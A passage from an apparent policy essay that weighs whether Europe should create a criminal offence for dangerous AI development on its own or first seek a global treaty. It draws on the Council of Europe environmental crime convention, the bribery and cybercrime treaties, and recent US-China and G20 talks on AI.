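The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member countries including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. Its *Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law* (2025) opened for signature on 3 December 2025 and follows the EU directive closely.

Article 31 requires parties to treat any intentional crime under the convention as a "particularly serious offence" if it causes catastrophic damage. The threshold is almost the same as in Article 3(3) of the directive. The word "ecocide" appears only in the preamble, but Stop Ecocide International's *Moldova, Portugal and the EU Sign New Council of Europe Convention* describes the offence as covering disasters "tantamount to ecocide".

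The convention is weaker than the directive in several respects. It requires states to make imprisonment available, but sets no minimum for the maximum term and gives no figures for company fines. States need not punish serious negligence. A permit that manifestly breaches the law still protects its holder unless it was obtained by fraud or corruption, so the metal-plating factory in the earlier example would probably escape liability. However, the convention goes further than the directive in expressly applying during armed conflict.

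Its rules on jurisdiction would suit AI less well. They cover offences committed on a state's territory and, unless the state opts out, offences committed by its nationals, but damage is not a separate ground for jurisdiction. Usefully, a state that refuses to extradite suspects only because they are its nationals must at least give its own courts the power to try them.

The convention needs ten ratifications to take effect, eight of them from Council of Europe members. In August 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law* listed the EU and seven states as signatories: Cyprus, Latvia, Luxembourg, Moldova, Montenegro, Portugal and Sweden. None had ratified it. Agence Europe reported that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee voted 20 to two on 3 June in favour of the EU joining the convention. A 1998 Council of Europe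 convention on the same subject never took effect because only Estonia ratified it.

Countries outside Europe can join once the convention is in force, but those that did not help to draft it need the agreement of every existing party. A committee of the parties monitors compliance and can express opinions, but it cannot impose penalties. A state can leave with three months' notice.

The Council of Europe already has a treaty on AI, its 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign it, though the United States does not appear to have ratified it. The convention requires governments to assess the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies for violations. It contains no criminal offences and exempts national security activities. It lets each government decide whether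 to apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. A protocol could add a crime, but would bind only the states that accepted it.

### Where the AI talks stand

Current talks on AI are about broad principles. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The announced topics do not include criminal offences.

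The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the countries had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements.

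None of these statements proposes a crime, and a vague commitment to keep humans in control would be a poor basis for one. The incident channel is more promising, because if both governments came to depend on prompt and honest reports, each would have reason to want the other to punish companies that hide incidents. Hiding incidents is already one of the clearest breaches an AI offence could cover.

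### The case for starting in Europe

Supporters of a regional law can argue that the EU can act without waiting for the United States or China, that developers will comply to keep their European customers, and that other countries will copy the law. The first claim is true, but the law would have to meet the "essential" test in the EU treaty and would take several years.

The second is less certain, because a developer can also leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its AI models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Developers may be quicker to withdraw over a criminal law than over a fine, because the people who decide whether to stay could go to prison. Withdrawal would deprive Europeans of the product without protecting them from a pathogen that somebody made with it elsewhere. A narrow offence makes withdrawal less likely, since a developer that evaluates its models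 and reports its incidents has little to fear from it.

The evidence that other countries copy the EU directive is mixed. Stop Ecocide International's *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening* records that Mauritius made ecocide a crime in April 2026, that Mexico's Congress received a bill in September, and that experts from 14 Latin American countries launched a model law in October. These cases show that the idea is spreading, but not that the directive is the cause. Stop Ecocide International campaigns in all these places, and several former Soviet states criminalised ecocide long before the EU acted. None of the countries that have recently taken up the idea is home to a leading AI developer.

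Bribery law is a closer comparison because it involved rival companies. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. American companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors from countries that still allowed such bribes, and their government spent years pressing other countries to pass similar laws. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a few non-members agreed on a treaty requiring similar offences. The American law did spread, but this took twenty years and diplomatic pressure from a superpower. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the law, arguing that it hurt American companies, and enforcement resumed on narrower terms that June.

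### The case for a global treaty first

Supporters of a global treaty warn of safe havens. If one country tolerates reckless development, the harm can spread everywhere, and companies may move to that country to avoid prosecution. Governments may then weaken their laws to attract or keep companies.

Relocation is a real danger, but it is easy to overstate. Training the most powerful models takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and engineers who may not want to move. Few countries can offer all of these at short notice. A company could more easily move its legal headquarters or release a model from an office abroad, so a good law would base liability on where the model is available or does harm. Open models are the hardest case, because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them across borders.

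Even if no company would relocate to avoid a criminal law, American officials may resist it because they fear that Chinese companies will gain from it, and Chinese officials may reason the same way. A treaty binding both countries would address that fear, which is the best argument for a global approach. But each government would need to believe that the other was prosecuting offenders, and if a country prosecuted no one, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was ignoring crimes or had none to prosecute.

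People who call for a treaty also assume that the important countries will join. The Rome Statute shows that they might not, since it has 125 members but lacks the United States, China and Russia. For AI, which countries join matters more than how many. An agreement among the few countries that host the leading developers would cover more of the danger than a treaty with a hundred members that left out two of those countries.

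Such an agreement may never come, and while Europe waited for it, a European prosecutor would have no suitable charge even against an executive who lived in Paris.

### Working on both

A regional law and a global treaty can support each other. The Council of Europe's environmental convention reproduced most of the directive's gravest offence within twenty months of the directive's adoption, which suggests that a finished regional text saves negotiators time. The organisation's 2001 convention on cybercrime has spread beyond Europe, and about eighty countries have joined it, including the United States and Japan.

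China and Russia stayed out of the cybercrime convention, and Russia pressed for a UN treaty instead. The UN General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. It contains many similar offences but, according to human rights groups, weaker safeguards. A regional text can therefore influence a global treaty without determining what it says, and rival states may reject a draft because of who wrote it. An EU law could also make European governments less flexible in later treaty talks. The environmental convention lets the EU and its member states define "unlawful" by reference to their own harmonised law, a concession that a global treaty might not include.

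A treaty requiring countries to create their own national offences would suit AI much better than an ICC amendment, because it could cover companies and would not require the United States or China to accept an international court. The EU could prepare its own narrow offence at the same time and offer the text as a draft for the treaty. If the talks failed, the EU would still have a law that applied to companies that sell there and executives who live or travel there. An offence based on the AI Act cannot reach a developer that blocks all European users, but a treaty could.
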